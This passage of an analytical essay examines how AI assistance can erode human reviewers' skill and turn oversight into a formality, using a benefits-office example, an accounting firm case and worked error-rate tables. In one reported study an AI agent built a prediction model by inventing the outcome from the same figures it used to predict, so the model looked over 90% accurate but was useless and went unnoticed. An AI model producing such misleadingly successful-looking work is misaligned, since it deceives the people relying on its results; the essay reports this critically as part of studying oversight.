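The evidence for this link is moderate, because it comes from comparing more and less skilled people instead of following the same people as their skill declines. In the mammogram experiment, for example, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones.

In the task that Ma and colleagues set, the data didn't record who had left the company, so the agent usually invented this information from some of the same figures it then used to make its predictions. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate but was useless. Of the 15 participants who got a working model, 11 had one with this flaw (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices), and none of them noticed.

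These numbers are too small to show whether expertise helped, and participants rated their own expertise. The only two who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were expert data scientists, so skill may be necessary to spot it. It isn't sufficient, though, since another expert handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than other people's.

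Participants then spent 30 minutes without AI, improving a flawed plan and reviewing a flawed analysis. About 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the tool it was about, but nobody noticed that its conclusions ignored correlations of almost zero. Skilled people can therefore miss errors when working without AI, so a missed error isn't in itself a sign of deskilling. The results also can't show that AI had weakened anyone's skills, because participants had used the agent for only half an hour and hadn't taken a similar test beforehand.

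#### Fewer corrections turn review into a formality

Under the structural definition, lost skill leads to nominal oversight only if the organisation responds by taking away something reviewers need, such as time. For example, if caseworkers lose skill and correct fewer recommendations, a manager who notices the drop might decide that review is hardly needed and double their quota.

The evidence for this is weak. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accounting firm's managers saw no need to enforce training while everything seemed to be going well. But the managers were reacting to reliable software, and they didn't yet know that anyone had lost skill. Bastani and Cachon find that paying people to stay vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, which also depends on the system improving. Both findings suggest that good AI can make organisations neglect review even if their reviewers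 haven't lost any skill.

#### Empty review teaches deference

A caseworker who gets into trouble for overriding a recommendation may stop overriding them. One who has 90 seconds per file may get used to clicking "accept" and keep doing it after the office gives her more time.

There is moderate evidence that time pressure immediately makes people rely more on AI, but only weak evidence that this becomes a lasting habit. The performance-pressure experiment found the immediate effect, but it doesn't show whether people would have kept relying more on AI after the pressure ended. An office could test this by giving some hurried caseworkers their ten minutes back and checking whether they start opening the files again.

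### Starting from the other end

The chain can begin even when nobody trusts the AI too much. Ruth, the caseworker with 90 seconds per file, distrusts the system but never has time to work out a claim herself, so she may lose the skill. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who follow a computer's instructions and so get no practice in thinking for themselves.

Deskilling can also lead to deference, because a caseworker who knows she is out of practice has a good reason to follow the system. But accepting errors she can no longer spot is overreliance only if she could have caught them with an available check, such as asking a colleague. So an office that measured only overreliance might see it fall while its caseworkers were losing skill.

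People can also resist this chain of failures. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control.

A feedback loop can also level off instead of spiralling out of control. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues draw the accounting firm's decline as a set of feedback loops, but they don't estimate how strong the loops are. If each of the five links passed on 80% of a change, measuring everything on the same scale for simplicity, only 33% of the change would be left after one full turn (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). An initial loss of 10 points of skill would cause a further loss of 3.3 points, then 1.1, and so on, levelling off at a total of about 15. Skill would spiral downwards only if a full turn returned at least 100% of the change.

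### Does checking take less skill than doing the work?

If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, reviewers can lose a lot of skill and still catch errors. Some checks are this easy, such as finding out whether a case cited in a legal brief exists. A caseworker who has forgotten how to calculate rent support can still see that a claimant's name is wrong.

Other errors are visible only to someone who knows what the right answer looks like. Bainbridge gives the example of an industrial process whose temperature or pressure has to follow a particular path over time. An operator who doesn't know the path can't tell when the process has left it. Similarly, the accountants could check the arithmetic in a report, but they couldn't notice that a step was missing if they didn't know it existed.

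The objection is therefore strongest when a system's typical mistakes are easy to see and it shows its evidence. As AI improves, it may make fewer obvious mistakes, and reviewers will then need more skill to catch the ones that remain.

### Does better AI make up for worse reviewers?

A decline in reviewers' skill may do little harm if the AI makes fewer errors for them to miss. The number that slip through depends on both:

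uncaught errors per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × the AI's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Over the next two years, their catch rate falls by a twentieth each quarter, to 53% (80% × 0.95⁸), while the AI's error rate falls to 2%.

Then the cases change. For example, many claimants start earning money through delivery apps, and the system's error rate rises to 10% because it misreads their irregular income.

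| | AI's error rate | Share caught | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors uncaught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| After two years | 2% | 53% | 11 | 9 |
| After two years, if skill had not declined | 2% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| After the cases change | 10% | 53% | 53 | 47 |
| After the cases change, if skill had not declined | 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |

The objection seems to hold for the first two years, because the number of uncaught errors barely changes, from 10 to about 9. An auditor who looked only at final decisions would find nothing wrong. But the office has lost most of the benefit of better AI, since only 4 errors would have gone uncaught if skill had not declined. When the cases change, the loss of skill leads to another 27 uncaught errors per 1,000 claims, or about 160 more wrong decisions a day in an office that decides 6,000 claims daily.

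The number of corrections doesn't reveal the problem either. It falls from 40 to 11, but most of that fall would have happened anyway because the AI improved. The office would need a planted-error test to see that the catch rate was falling. With 50 planted errors, caseworkers would catch about 40 at the start, 38 after one quarter and 33 after a year. Chance could explain a difference of that size, so the office might need more planted errors or a longer wait to be sure.

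The steady decline is an assumption, and nobody has measured how fast reviewers' catch rates fall. Skill might level off well above 53%. The new errors might also be easier to spot than the old ones, especially if claimants complain. The result also depends on how likely such a change is, since an office whose cases never change would lose much less from its reviewers' decline than one whose rules change every year.

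### Interrupting the chain

Organisations can stop one failure from causing the next at any stage, and the accounting firm's case shows that people can rebuild lost skill. But the firm acted only after its clients had complained, and it could recover slowly because nobody's safety was at stake. An airline or a hospital would have to act before anything went wrong.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The World Economic Forum article likewise recommends that institutions require structured practice without AI. In the benefits office, having each of 100 caseworkers decide three claims a day without a recommendation would take 50 hours a day. If this kept the catch rate at 80%, by the end of the two years it would prevent about 32 wrong decisions a day, each taking roughly an hour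 and a half of caseworkers' time to prevent. After the cases changed, that would fall to about 20 minutes. Whether three claims a day would be enough to maintain the catch rate is unknown.

Spreading knowledge among several people also matters. The accounting firm relied on one trained person, so it lost most of its remaining expertise when that person resigned.

Rewarding people for catching planted errors would give them a reason to keep checking. But Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to hold operators' attention, because they would stop trusting it. If a system is wrong in 2% of files and the office plants errors in another 2%, the system will seem to be wrong twice as often as it is, and caseworkers may start rejecting good recommendations. The office could reduce this risk by telling caseworkers afterwards which errors it had planted.

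Managers can also look for early signs of lost skill without a formal test. The head of the accounting unit asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report. A manager in the benefits office could pick a few accepted claims each week and ask the caseworker how the system calculated the amount.
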